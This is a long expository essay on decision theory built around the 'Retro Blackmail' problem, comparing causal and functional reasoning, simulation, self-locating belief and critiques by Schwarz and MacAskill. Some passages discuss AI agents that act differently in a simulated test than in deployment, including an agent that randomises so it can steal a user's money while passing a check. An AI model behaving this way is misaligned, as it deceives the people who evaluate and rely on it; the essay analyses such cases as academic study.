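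A causal agent can repair its tendency to defect against a copy because it regards that tendency as a fault until the copy exists. With Retro Blackmail, the agent doesn't regard its vulnerability as a fault even at the start, so it has no reason to repair it. More intelligence or more time to think won't help as long as the agent keeps the causal formula, because more careful calculation will only give it a more exact value for 50(1 − q).

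The agent can still see that it would be better off if its programmers had made it refuse such demands from the beginning, because its original source code would then have been different and the researcher would have left it alone. Under the causal formula, this is a good reason for programmers to write a different program, but it gives an agent already running no reason to edit itself.

### From the Purdue talk to the paper

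Soares (2014) argued against standard decision theory in *Why Ain't You Rich?*, a talk at Purdue University's Dawn or Doom conference on 18 September 2014. The talk included an adversary who simulates an earlier stage of a program that began as a causal agent. Soares also asked whether there is a formal theory of rationality that people would want a superintelligence to use. The title is a question that one-boxers traditionally ask two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was a research fellow, had advertised the talk with the claim that modern decision theories lose systematically in many games.

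The argument also appeared in a 2014 technical report that Soares and Fallenstein wrote for the institute. AGI-2015, a conference on artificial general intelligence, accepted a shorter version of the paper.

Soares and Fallenstein use Retro Blackmail as part of their reply to the objection that programmers need not work out a good decision theory first if a machine is intelligent enough to improve its own way of making decisions. They accept that a causal agent would remove much of its own bad behaviour. But it would judge each proposed change by the causal formula, and by that formula the patch against Retro Blackmail makes things worse.

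## What must the adversary know, and how could the agent stop it?

The researcher in Retro Blackmail collects his $100 million only if he can get the agent's original source code, or enough information to reconstruct it. He must also be able to work out what the agent will turn itself into and whether that version will pay. Finally, the agent must believe his threat, even though carrying it out would cost him as much as it would cost the agent.

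### Getting hold of the original program

The simplest way to get the code is to steal it. Copies of a program remain in backups and with anyone who tested an early version, and the agent doesn't change those copies when it edits the program it is running. Some owners also give the code away. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview with Filan, Oesterheld imagines a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to donate to other charities. The charity could publish the system's source code so that others know how the system will act, or say nothing about how the system works. If it publishes the code, blackmailers can read it too, and the charity can't take it back.

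The researcher may not need the exact code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, model partial access by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be running. The distribution may identify the right program, give no information about it, or give partial information, such as that the opponent comes from the same company. In Retro Blackmail, partial information can be enough if all the candidates would respond in the same way. A researcher who knows only that a certain firm builds causal agents may have thousands of possible programs to consider, but he can expect nearly all of them to decline the patch and pay. He needs the code mainly to rule out exceptions, such as a built-in rule against paying ransoms.

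A powerful enough adversary might infer the agent's code without access to it. In principle, it could work out the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, simulate history up to the agent's creation, and read the program from the simulation. But quantum events seem to be truly random, and if they are, the same initial state could lead to many histories. The adversary would also have to locate the agent within the simulated universe. Many places could fit its observations, and they may contain different agents. The adversary is again left with a probability distribution over programs, which is enough for blackmail if nearly all of them would pay.

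### Predicting the edit

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to simulate another. They warn that the simulated player might supply fake source code, or change the code after sharing it. The agent in Retro Blackmail can change its code, so the researcher's simulation includes the offer of the patch.

The adversary's simulation may leave out something the real agent has learned since he took the code. For most agents this could make the prediction wrong, but a causal agent declines the patch whenever q, its credence that the simulated original will adopt the patch, is below 1. A missing detail matters only if it changes the payoffs or gives the agent's edit some causal influence over the adversary.

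Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof "two sides of the same coin", because a successful simulation is a proof of what the program does. For a causal agent, the causal calculation is a much shorter proof, and it holds for every program that applies the formula to this problem and has any doubt about q.

A superficial reading of the code is less reliable. Oesterheld tells Filan about an early tournament for programs that could read each other's code, where many programs only checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. As he remembers it, the winner contained the right words and defected anyway. An agent could fool a careless blackmailer in the same way.

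### How accurate must the prediction be?

For simplicity, Soares and Fallenstein assume the researcher is a perfect predictor. The thresholds below are calculated from their payoffs and do not appear in their paper.

Let w be the researcher's confidence that the agent will pay. If he releases the virus, he gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it refuses, so his expected gain in millions is

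100w − 150(1 − w) = 250w − 150.

This is positive if w is above 0.6, so a risk-neutral researcher must be more than 60% confident. A risk-averse one must be more confident than that, for example about 77% if he has $200 million and his utility is the logarithm of his wealth.

To see what accuracy means for the agent, suppose that he releases the virus whenever he predicts payment, and that he is right with probability a whether or not the agent has the patch. The expected payoffs are:

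- With the patch: −150(1 − a)
- Without the patch: −100a

The patch is better if a is above 0.6. At a = 0.9, an agent with the patch loses $15 million on average and one without it loses $90 million. If the researcher is guessing, so that a = 0.5, the patch is a mistake, because an agent with it loses $75 million on average and one without it loses $50 million. The threshold is the same for both sides because the researcher gains what the agent pays and the virus costs them the same amount.

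A causal agent would reject this comparison because it lets the probability of the virus vary with the agent's choice. But the figures show how agents with and without the patch would fare on average against such a researcher.

The adversary may make one of his two kinds of error more often than the other. If he threatens a fraction f of the agents that would refuse and a fraction t of those that would pay, the patch is better whenever f is less than two thirds of t. For example, a cautious researcher might miss half of the agents that would pay and threaten only 2% of those that would refuse. Agents with the patch would then lose $3 million on average, compared with $50 million for those without it.

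His confidence also depends on how common refusal is. Suppose he is right about 90% of the agents that would pay and 90% of those that would refuse. If half of all agents would refuse, a prediction of payment is correct 90% of the time. If nine in ten would refuse, it is correct only half the time, which is too rarely for him to risk releasing the virus. Widespread refusal would then protect even the agents that would pay. It wouldn't protect a program that he recognises as a causal agent, because he would judge it by the record of other causal agents.

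### Threats that would hurt both sides

Suppose the researcher had only threatened to release the virus unless the agent paid. If the agent refused, releasing it would cost him $150 million and gain him nothing, so a causal agent that thought him rational could ignore the threat. He avoids this problem by releasing the virus before he demands payment, so he has no threat left to carry out. This means he takes the whole risk in advance, so he must be confident in the prediction.

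An adversary can also make a threat credible by modifying itself. In a case from online discussions of decision theory, a machine rewrites its own program so that it will start a war with any successor of a causal agent unless the successor hands over 99% of its resources. It will fight even if the war destroys both of them. When they meet, the successor treats the machine's program as fixed. Keeping 1% is better than being destroyed, so it hands over the rest.

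Almost any agent would give up 99% to avoid certain destruction, but the machine first has to decide whether binding itself to threaten that agent is worthwhile. It can count on a large gain from a causal successor, but may expect much less from an agent that takes logical dependence into account, because that agent would consider how its response affects the machine's decision to bind itself.

Another objection is that war wastes resources, so two sufficiently rational agents would estimate who would win and divide the resources accordingly. But the machine doesn't expect to fight. Its threat changes the settlement to 99 to 1, and both sides still avoid the war.

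The machine must also convince its target that it has bound itself, since bluffing would be easier. One proposal is for both parties to watch a secure recording device being built, so that the target knows it is reliable and the machine knows it isn't a bomb. The target then gives the device to the machine, which rewrites itself while the device records the process. Afterward, the target takes the device back and checks the new code.

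With this method, the target learns about the plan before the machine binds itself. A causal agent could use the warning to edit itself to refuse, and it would have a causal reason to do so if the machine was going to check its current program before going ahead. If the machine relies on the agent's original source code, the agent faces the same situation as in Retro Blackmail and sees no benefit in the edit. A machine that could prove its code without the target's help wouldn't have to give even this warning, but it is unclear how it could do that.

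### Defences that a causal agent would accept

A causal agent will pay for anything that physically lowers the chance of the virus or reduces its own loss if the virus comes. For example, it would destroy archived copies of its original program if it could do so before anyone stole them. If this lowered the chance of blackmail from 90% to 20%, it would be worth up to $70 million to an agent that would pay $100 million if blackmailed. The agent might also leave a fake archive for the researcher to find, containing a program that refuses all demands.

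The causal successor could also hide its history. Suppose the researcher knows that causal agents pay, but can't tell whether this agent began as one or was built to refuse. If he thinks there is more than a 40% chance that it was built to refuse, he is less than 60% confident of payment. He will then leave the agent alone even if he is risk-neutral, although the agent would have paid.

Making the code harder to analyse is less useful. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, note that someone in a fully adversarial relationship might obscure a robot's design to raise the cost of simulating it. The earlier paper by Kovařík and colleagues provides a way to calculate when this would stop the researcher. It defines the value of simulating as the extra utility that the simulator gains from knowing the other player's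 action in advance. With the payoffs of Retro Blackmail, a perfect simulation is worth the smaller of 100w and 150(1 − w), in millions of dollars, where w is the researcher's probability that the agent will pay. The simulation is worth $60 million if he is 60% confident that the agent will pay, but only $1.5 million if he is 99% confident.

The adversary won't simulate the agent if doing so takes more effort than it is worth. But if he is already 99% confident that he is dealing with a causal agent, he will release the virus without running a simulation. Obscure code therefore protects the agent only if it also makes him doubt that the agent is causal.

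Reducing the damage can work better than the patch. Suppose the agent could move enough money out of the stock market to cut its loss from the virus to $60 million. It would then refuse to pay $100 million, and by the causal formula the move is worth $40(1 − q) million, where q is now its credence that the simulated original will also make itself refuse, by this move or by the patch. If the move is cheap enough, both the agent and the simulated original will make it, and the researcher will foresee the refusal and go away. The agent then gets the protection it would have turned down as a patch. Cutting the loss only to $120 million would not help, because paying would still be cheaper.

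The agent's best defence may be to show the researcher its new program before he decides. Suppose the agent is sure that the simulated original will decline the patch, and let c be the probability that the researcher will inspect the agent's current program before releasing the virus. In millions, the causal formula gives:

- Adopting the patch: −150(1 − c)
- Declining the patch: −100

If the researcher inspects an agent without the patch, he sees that it will pay and releases the virus, but he leaves a patched agent alone. A causal agent will therefore adopt the patch if c is above one third. Since the researcher can foresee this, he needs the agent to believe he is unlikely to look. He might stay anonymous, for example, or make it known that he reads no messages. In Soares and Fallenstein's scenario, the agent has no way to contact him.

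### Acting unpredictably

The agent could also try to act randomly. Kovařík and colleagues distinguish between a simulator who can predict the agent's exact action and one who learns only the probabilities. If the agent picks rock, paper or scissors at random, the first would win every game, but the second would gain nothing.

A robot can take advantage of a simulator who learns only the probabilities of its actions. In one game, Alice can lend a robot $100,000. She gains $20,000 if it cooperates and loses the $100,000 if it cheats. A robot that cooperates just over five sixths of the time offers her a small expected profit, so if she has already paid for the simulation, she will lend it the money. But the profit doesn't cover the cost of the simulation. Alice foresees this, so she neither simulates nor lends, and both sides lose the benefit of cooperation.

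The blackmailer is in a similar position. If he can't predict the random choice, the agent can deter him by refusing slightly more than 40% of the time, which makes his expected gain negative. But a causal agent would also reject this partial patch, because refusing 40% of the time would raise its expected loss from $100 million to $120 million if the virus came, and by the causal formula the patch has no effect on whether the virus comes.

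An adversary who runs the simulation many times is likely to see a random refusal. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) considers simulators who test an agent several times before deploying it. If the agent misbehaves with a fixed probability in each test, its chance of escaping notice falls exponentially with the number of tests. Similarly, an agent that refuses blackmail 40% of the time would have only a 0.6% chance of paying in all of ten independent simulations, though this agent, unlike the misbehaving one, benefits when the simulator notices.

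Randomising can benefit an agent that would gain by acting differently in the simulation and in reality. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes an AI agent that manages a user's money. The agent gets a payoff of 1 if it invests the money and 3 if it steals it. The user first simulates the agent once and gives it nothing to manage if it steals in the simulation. The agent can't tell the simulation from reality, so it must use the same probability p of investing in both. Its expected payoff is p × (p + 3(1 − p)), which is highest at p = ¾, where it equals 9/8, compared with 1 if it always invests.

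Randomising over the patch in Retro Blackmail has no such advantage. Suppose the agent and the simulated original each adopt the patch with probability s, using independent random draws, and the researcher releases the virus if the simulated original declines. The expected loss in millions is (1 − s)(100 + 50s). It falls from 100 at s = 0 to 62.5 at s = 0.5 and 0 at s = 1, so adopting the patch with certainty is best. If the simulated original adopts it, the agent loses nothing either way, so it has no reason to act differently.

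### When simulation helps the simulated player

In the 2023 paper, Kovařík and colleagues show that an agent can benefit from being easy to simulate. Alice has $100,000 and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant is honest, she and Bobble each gain $25,000, but Bobble could program it to steal everything. Without simulation, she expects theft and declines the assistant. Suppose instead that she can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, which can't tell that it is in a simulation. In one equilibrium, she simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without simulating, while Bobble programs it to steal only 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

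They also consider threat games, which have one equilibrium that favours the simulator and another that favours the simulated player. If someone subsidises simulation so that the simulator always uses it, the equilibrium that favours the simulator disappears. The simulated player in effect moves first, and the simulator responds as best he can to what he sees. In a blackmail game, the simulated player would refuse and the blackmailer would not release the virus.

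This result depends on the simulator always responding in his own interest and never carrying out a threat that would only hurt him. The machine that binds itself to fight a ruinous war violates this assumption. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption limits their results.

Retro Blackmail differs from these games in when the simulated player makes its choice. Bobble programs its assistant before Alice runs the simulation, so that choice causally affects what she sees. A causal company therefore has a reason to make the assistant honest most of the time. In Retro Blackmail, only the programmers were ever in Bobble's position, when they wrote the original source code.

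### A patch from outside

The programmers could also install the patch themselves. If they did so secretly, the outcome would be as bad as with the engineer's interference, because the researcher would still expect payment. The patch protects the agent only if the researcher learns of it or foresees it before he decides.

The programmers could prevent the attack with a public policy of installing the patch in every agent at 7:00, whatever the agent wants. The researcher would include this policy in his simulation, see that the agent will refuse, and leave it alone. The agent could also foresee that the simulated original will receive the patch, so it would no longer expect the virus and would have no reason to resist.

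The policy fails, however, if the programmers let the agent buy its way out, as they did in the $49 million case.

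## What if the agent might itself be the simulation?

The causal case against the patch assumes the agent knows it is the real one. But the researcher's simulated agent runs the same code, is told the same story and is offered the same patch. If the agent can't rule out that it is the simulated one, its choice may cause the researcher to release the virus or hold it back, and causal decision theory requires the agent to count that effect.

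This reply comes from discussions of Newcomb's problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the statistician Radford Neal proposed versions of it in 2005 and 2006, and Neal works it out in detail in *When to take one box, when to take two*. Suppose a player thinks it equally likely that he is the real player and that he is the predictor's simulation. If he is real, taking one box costs him $1,000. If he is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real player's opaque box. By the causal formula, taking one box is better by

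0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The formula is the same as before, and only the player's beliefs about himself have changed. With these stakes, any credence above 1 in 1,001 that he is simulated would be enough.

### The calculation for the patch

The same reasoning can be applied to Retro Blackmail. The calculation below is an extension of that case and does not appear in Soares and Fallenstein's paper. Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulated program, and r the chance that the other instance adopts the patch. As before, an agent without the patch pays if the virus comes. The entries are the real agent's expected payoffs in millions of dollars:

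| | This agent is real | This agent is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopts the patch** | −150(1 − r) | 0 |
| **Declines the patch** | −100(1 − r) | −(100 + 50r) |

The left column is the original causal calculation, with r in place of q. In the right column, adopting the patch makes the researcher give up, so the real agent loses nothing. Declining it makes him release the virus. The real agent then loses 150 if it has the patch and 100 if it doesn't, which averages 100 + 50r. Adopting is therefore better by

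s(100 + 50r) − 50(1 − s)(1 − r),

which simplifies to 150s − 50(1 − r).

If the agent is sure that the other instance will decline, r is 0 and adopting is better whenever s is above one third. If the agent thinks it is as likely to be simulated as real, s is one half and the advantage of adopting is 25 + 50r. This is positive for every r, so the agent will adopt the patch whatever it expects the other instance to do. The researcher sees this in his simulation and leaves the real agent alone.

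When s is below one third, the outcome depends on what the agent expects. At s = 0.2, the two options tie when r is 0.4. An agent that thinks the other instance is less than 40% likely to adopt the patch will decline it. The other instance reasons the same way and also declines, so the pessimistic expectation comes true.

An agent that reasons like this may not need the patch. Suppose an unpatched agent sees the researcher's demand and thinks the other instance would pay. If it is simulated, refusing saves the real agent $100 million, and if it is real, refusing costs an extra $50 million. Refusing is again better if its credence that it is simulated is above one third. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent following the best policy acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only the blackmailer's prediction.

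### How likely is the agent to be simulated?

A self-locating belief is a belief about which person, place or time in the world is one's own. An agent may know every fact about the researcher's plan and still not know whether it is the simulation or the real agent. If there is one of each and the agent can't tell which it is, one half seems the natural credence for each possibility.

What the agent should believe is less clear when the simulation might not exist. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) illustrates this with a Newcomb predictor who is right 75% of the time. She tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she simulates the player and acts on the result. If it lands heads, she fills the opaque box at random. So there are two instances of the player on tails but only one on heads.

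The two main ways for the player to assign credence to being simulated are called halfing and thirding. In halfing, he reasons that he would face the boxes whichever way the coin fell, so he learns nothing about the toss from facing them. He gives tails a credence of one half and divides it equally between the two instances, which leaves one quarter for being simulated. In thirding, he counts the expected number of instances in each position. The three positions are equally common, so his credence that he is simulated is one third. The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman is woken once or twice depending on a coin toss, can't remember any earlier waking, and must say how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

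In Newcomb's problem the disagreement hardly matters, because both answers are far above 1 in 1,001. But in Retro Blackmail the two answers can fall on either side of the threshold. Suppose the researcher runs the program with probability 0.6, and otherwise makes an equally accurate prediction without running it. Thirding gives a credence of 0.6/1.6 = 0.375 in being simulated, and halfing gives 0.3. If each expects its other instance to decline, the thirder adopts the patch and the halfer declines it. With that expectation, the thirder adopts the patch when the chance of a simulation is above one half, and the halfer does so when it is above two thirds.

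Neal's argument is about people, and he doubts that anyone could simulate every person's choices perfectly. He sees no such difficulty with programs, but he isn't sure that a program should make decisions the same way a person should, partly because two identical runs might amount to one conscious being. In that case, it might make no sense for the agent to ask which instance it is.

### When causal choice can match the best policy

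To see how far this approach can go, Cooper and colleagues compare the policy that is best in advance with what a causal agent would choose, given suitable self-locating beliefs. They call a policy ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it finds no act with better causal consequences.

In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed that if other parts of the world depend on the agent only through exact copies of it, the policy that is best in advance is always ratifiable for a causal agent that uses thirding. Retro Blackmail with one simulation is such a case. As r rises, the average loss when both instances randomise, (1 − r)(100 + 50r), falls at a rate of 50 + 100r, which is twice the causal advantage of 25 + 50r because there are two instances. Adopting the patch with certainty is the only ratifiable policy.

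Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and lookalikes that are not exact copies. In their main example, the twins Dorothea and Theodora play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dorothea chooses once. Theodora chooses twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Theodora's chance of cooperating each time varies with Dorothea's just as it would if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking and copied the majority five times out of six. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations of her and one real Dorothea, so her credence that she is simulated is 6/7.

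Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, and this policy is ratifiable. Always defecting is also ratifiable, as is cooperating about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy of all. The result guarantees that a causal agent can settle on the best policy, but the agent may settle on a worse one.

An adversary could exploit this gap. Suppose the researcher runs the original program three times and releases the virus unless at least two of the runs adopt the patch. There are now three simulated agents and one real one, so the agent's credence that it is simulated rises to three quarters. But if it expects the others to decline, adopting the patch in a simulation gains nothing, because one adoption can't stop the release. If it is real, adopting costs $50 million, so declining is better in expectation by 0.25 × $50 million = $12.5 million.

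If the program is deterministic, the three runs always agree. A causal agent treats the other two runs as fixed and knows that they match each other, so it never expects its own run to decide the majority. Adopting the patch then loses 12.5(1 − r). Declining is therefore better for every r below 1, as in the original calculation, so adding two runs makes the attack work again.

The reply is stronger if the program can randomise and each run does so independently. There is then some chance that the agent's own choice decides the outcome. Adopting the patch is better if the agent thinks each of the other instances will adopt it with a probability between about 9% and 100%. Neal analyses Newcomb's problem with three simulations and finds that a player does best by taking one box about 99.98% of the time, which earns an average of eight cents more than always taking one box. He uses this to argue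 that the real and simulated players shouldn't be regarded as a single person who necessarily makes the same choice.

### The conditions on the result

Cooper and colleagues assume that the predictor's behaviour changes continuously with the agent's policy, and most of their results also require the change to be smooth. A researcher might read the exact probability of payment from the code and release the virus only if it is above 60%. His behaviour then jumps at the cutoff, so the guarantee doesn't cover him. In Retro Blackmail, the patch would still be ratifiable, since an agent certain to adopt it expects no virus. But declining the patch would be ratifiable too, because a slightly higher chance of refusal wouldn't change the researcher's decision.

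No choice of self-locating beliefs can remove this condition entirely. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with such jumps, the best policy isn't ratifiable under any beliefs that meet two modest requirements. The agent must give some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

They also assume that instances randomise independently, and use a game to show why. An agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in the box the simulated agent didn't take, or in a random box if it took neither. If the two instances can't randomise independently, they always make the same choice, so buying a box always loses $1 and the best policy is to take neither. But a causal agent that might be real will want to buy one, because at least one box seems to be worth more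 than $1 on average whatever the simulated agent does.

### Predicting without a simulation

The researcher may predict the agent from its decision theory alone, without running the program. No simulated agent exists in that case, so s is 0 and the agent declines the patch. Neal accepts this kind of result. He thinks a causal agent should take both boxes when the predictor works from categories such as a person's background or habits.

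Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent could identify with the prediction anyway. If something is sure to act as the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as a copy, whatever it is made of. Their most general method doesn't need any simulations. It bases the agent's credence that it is the prediction on how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the agent's policy. If the researcher's chance of foreseeing the patch always equals the agent's chance of adopting it, the method can assign a credence of one half, the same as for a real simulation.

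In theory, then, they can answer this objection as long as the researcher's response is smooth. But the credences become hard to interpret, because someone who wanted to know where she was would expect a single answer, and many different sets of credences satisfy their definition. All of these sets make the same policies ratifiable. In one version of the twins' dilemma, Dorothea's credence that she is herself is one third by one of their methods and one sixth by another.

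A set of notes on Carlsmith's essay, *notes on can you control the past*, gives another reason to identify with a prediction. It describes a predictor called Omicron who can't foresee what a person will draw but can easily foresee whether he will take one box. Omicron's reasoning may well contain the person's way of deciding a simple problem, even though it doesn't contain the whole person. The researcher's reasoning about the patch might likewise contain the agent's calculation. But an agent that identifies with its calculation wherever it occurs is already close to treating logical dependence as a kind of control. Cooper and colleagues point out that the two views still differ, because in the simulation reply an instance influences either the prediction or the real act, while theories based on logical dependence let one decision influence both.

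### Telling the simulation from reality

The real agent might notice something that the researcher can't imitate, such as a signed message from its programmers. It would then know that it was real and, following the causal formula, decline the patch. But the researcher acts on what the simulated program does. If that program notices that the message is missing, it knows that it is simulated and adopts the patch, which saves the real agent at least $100 million. Because the simulation is poor, the researcher goes away, even though the real agent would have paid.

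The agent is in more danger if the simulated program is wrongly convinced that it is real. Neal mentions the view that a simulated person would be a "zombie" without consciousness, so anyone who is conscious can be sure he isn't simulated. If a program reasoned like this, its simulated copy would also conclude that it was real and decline the patch, and the adversary would blackmail the real program.

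Cooper and colleagues also cover agents who can see that they differ, such as twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma whose shoes are different colours. If each twin gives credence only to being someone who sees what she sees, she gives none to being the other twin, and she defects. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow credence in being anyone whose choice depends on one's own, and their results carry over to agents that can make several different observations. But a twin who sees that her shoes are red would then have to give some credence to being the twin in blue shoes. That may help her choose well, but it is hard to defend as a belief about who she is.

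### Does the simulated agent care?

The calculation also assumes that a simulated agent would want to prevent the real agent's losses. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post that defends the reply, admits that this assumption may fail. Cooper and colleagues don't defend it, because their model gives every instance the same utility function. Their results therefore don't apply to an agent whose simulated copy has different interests.

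Suppose a simulated agent gives the real agent's losses only a fraction g of the weight it would give its own. With s at one half and r at 0, adopting the patch is better than declining by 50g − 25, so the agent should adopt it only if g is above one half. If g is 0, the agent should decide as if it were certainly real, and therefore decline.

Neal thinks complete indifference would be bizarre, since the simulated person has almost the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure that he isn't the real one. Neal also doubts that such indifference is coherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about himself as he is now would have no reason to care about his own future.

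For a program, the answer depends on how its programmers defined its goal. If the trading program values the balance of a particular bank account, its simulated copy values the same account and has a reason to protect it. If it values whatever balance it sees on its own screen, the copy will try to protect the imaginary money in the researcher's mock-up. When he shows it the demand, refusing costs 150 and paying costs 100, so the copy declines the patch even if it knows it is simulated. According to the forum post, a designer would probably want to build in concern for the real agent.

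## Is the agent wrong to refuse the patch, and is the test fair?

A defender of causal decision theory can accept everything that happens in Retro Blackmail, including the loss of $100 million, and still hold that the agent was right to decline the patch. When the patch is offered, the original source code already exists, and nothing can change what a simulation of it will do. The patch can therefore only add to the agent's losses.

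In a familiar argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a friend who can see into the opaque box advises taking both, whatever she sees there. The agent in Retro Blackmail might have a similar friend, who has already run its original program through the researcher's simulation. If the program adopted the patch in her run, she will tell the agent that it doesn't need the patch. If the program declined, she will warn the agent against it. Since she wouldn't recommend the patch in either case, it seems perverse for the agent to adopt it just because it doesn't know what she knows.

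### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers this question, and a program that adopted the patch could ask a causal agent the same thing. Lewis gave the usual causal reply, that the predictor rewards irrationality. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) cite a similar reply by the philosopher James Joyce, that a causal agent makes the best of whatever situation it is in. The blackmailed agent can say the same, because once the virus is out, it loses 100, while an agent that refused would lose 150.

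Carlsmith imagines a being who pays people to believe that Paris is in Ohio. The example supports this defence because it shows that a change to oneself can be profitable without being sound.

Retro Blackmail doesn't reward agents arbitrarily. Suppose the researcher has the code of a thousand causal agents and a thousand programs that take logical dependence into account. Someone offers each of them the patch before it has seen any virus, and each is free to adopt it. The causal agents lose a total of $100 billion, and the other programs lose nothing. A causal theorist will object that the two groups were never in the same situation, since the virus was only on its way to the causal agents. But that difference depended on the choice each program makes when offered the patch.

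The friend's advice is also less useful than it looks. The simulated original heard no report from a friend, so an agent that has heard one has a different input. Its choice no longer has to match the simulated one, and it should take the advice. But until the agent asks, it is in exactly the simulated original's position, and what the friend would say depends logically on what the agent is about to decide.

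### Paying a blackmailer one dollar

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues the causal case using a much smaller demand in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. In his example, a man has done something that would ruin him if revealed, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and the man knows he will never face such a demand again.

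Schwarz thinks the blackmailed man should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse, because a blackmailer would probably have left him alone if he were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz objects that the man is already being blackmailed, so escaping blackmail isn't one of his options.

The verdict seems harsh partly because the demand is tiny compared with the damage. Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, ruin counts as a loss of $1 million, and he threatens everyone who would pay. Refusing is then the better policy only if he mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million, so a functional agent would pay unless it thought him extraordinarily accurate. In Retro Blackmail, refusing is better as long as he threatens fewer than two refusers in three.

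A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that no refuser could face a demand from an infallible blackmailer. If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, refusers still face demands less often than payers do, and so end up better off. Schwarz answered that he had meant a fallible blackmailer. He grants that selfish functional agents often do better than selfish causal agents on average. But he prefers to compare agents across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them, and the payer usually does better by that test. He admits that he can't prove this test is better.

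Another reply, which a reader quoted to Schwarz, is that the person facing the demand may be only a hypothetical version of himself. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

His test gives a clear result once the virus is out, because payers then lose 100 and refusers lose 150. The result is less clear at step 2, when the agent chooses whether to adopt the patch. All the agents offered the patch seem to face the same problem, and those that adopt it lose nothing while those that decline lose 100. The test gives the causal verdict only if one counts "offered the patch with a virus on the way" and "offered the patch with no virus on the way" as different problems, even though the agent can't tell which one it faces.

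Schwarz also proposes protecting an agent by changing what it wants. A proud man who would rather be exposed than give in will refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. The trading program could be built the same way. If its original values treated giving in as an extra loss of $60 million, it would count paying as a loss of $160 million and refusing as a loss of $150 million. It would refuse while following the causal formula exactly, and the researcher would see this in the code.

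Schwarz's remedy is advice for the programmers, however, because an agent without this pride can't acquire it in time. At step 2 the agent judges any change of values by its current values, and by those values a change that would make it refuse is worth exactly as much as the patch.

### MacAskill's bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of both the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. Functional decision theory violates this principle in a case MacAskill calls Bomb.

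An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted it would take Right. She made a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and the agent can see the bomb. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left, because if the agent's algorithm output Left, there would almost certainly be no bomb and the agent would save $100.

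A blackmailed agent faces a milder version of this choice. Once the virus is out, the agent is certain to lose 100 if it pays and 150 if it refuses, so MacAskill's principle requires it to pay. The patch makes the agent break the principle if it ever receives the demand. But the principle doesn't apply to the decision to adopt the patch, because the agent is still uncertain whether the virus will come. And if the researcher predicts perfectly, an agent that adopts the patch never receives the demand.

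In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski argued that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents get into it, and should then judge them by how they fare across that whole setup. By this standard, taking Left in Bomb kills the agent once in a trillion trillion cases, while taking Right nearly always costs it $100. Left is the better policy unless the agent values its life at more than $100 trillion trillion. Retro Blackmail already describes its setup step by step, and in that setup the patch saves $100 million.

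This doesn't answer MacAskill directly, since he asks what someone should do after seeing the bomb. Another comment under the essay notes that his case leaves unclear what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, it will take Left. A real agent that does see one then knows the predictor has made a mistake, and even an updateless agent takes Right. Retro Blackmail is clear on this point, because the researcher shows the simulated program the same offer, and if necessary the same demand, that the real one would see.

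MacAskill proposes a compromise that applies causal decision theory separately to acts and to kinds of agent. Giving in to blackmail can then be the right act even though a refuser is the right kind of agent to be. This works for ordinary blackmail, where becoming a refuser deters blackmailers. In Retro Blackmail, becoming a refuser at step 2 has no effect on the researcher, who looks only at the older code. The causal formula therefore ranks being a refuser below being a payer, for the same reason it ranks the patch below doing nothing. The compromise recommends being a refuser only to whoever writes the original source code.

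### When are two programs running the same algorithm?

Functional decision theory depends on when two processes count as running the same algorithm, and MacAskill doubts that there is any fact of the matter. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. The two machines compute different functions if the foreigners read the sign as we do, but the same function in a different notation if they read it the opposite way. Which description is correct therefore depends on how people interpret the sign, not on anything inside the calculators.

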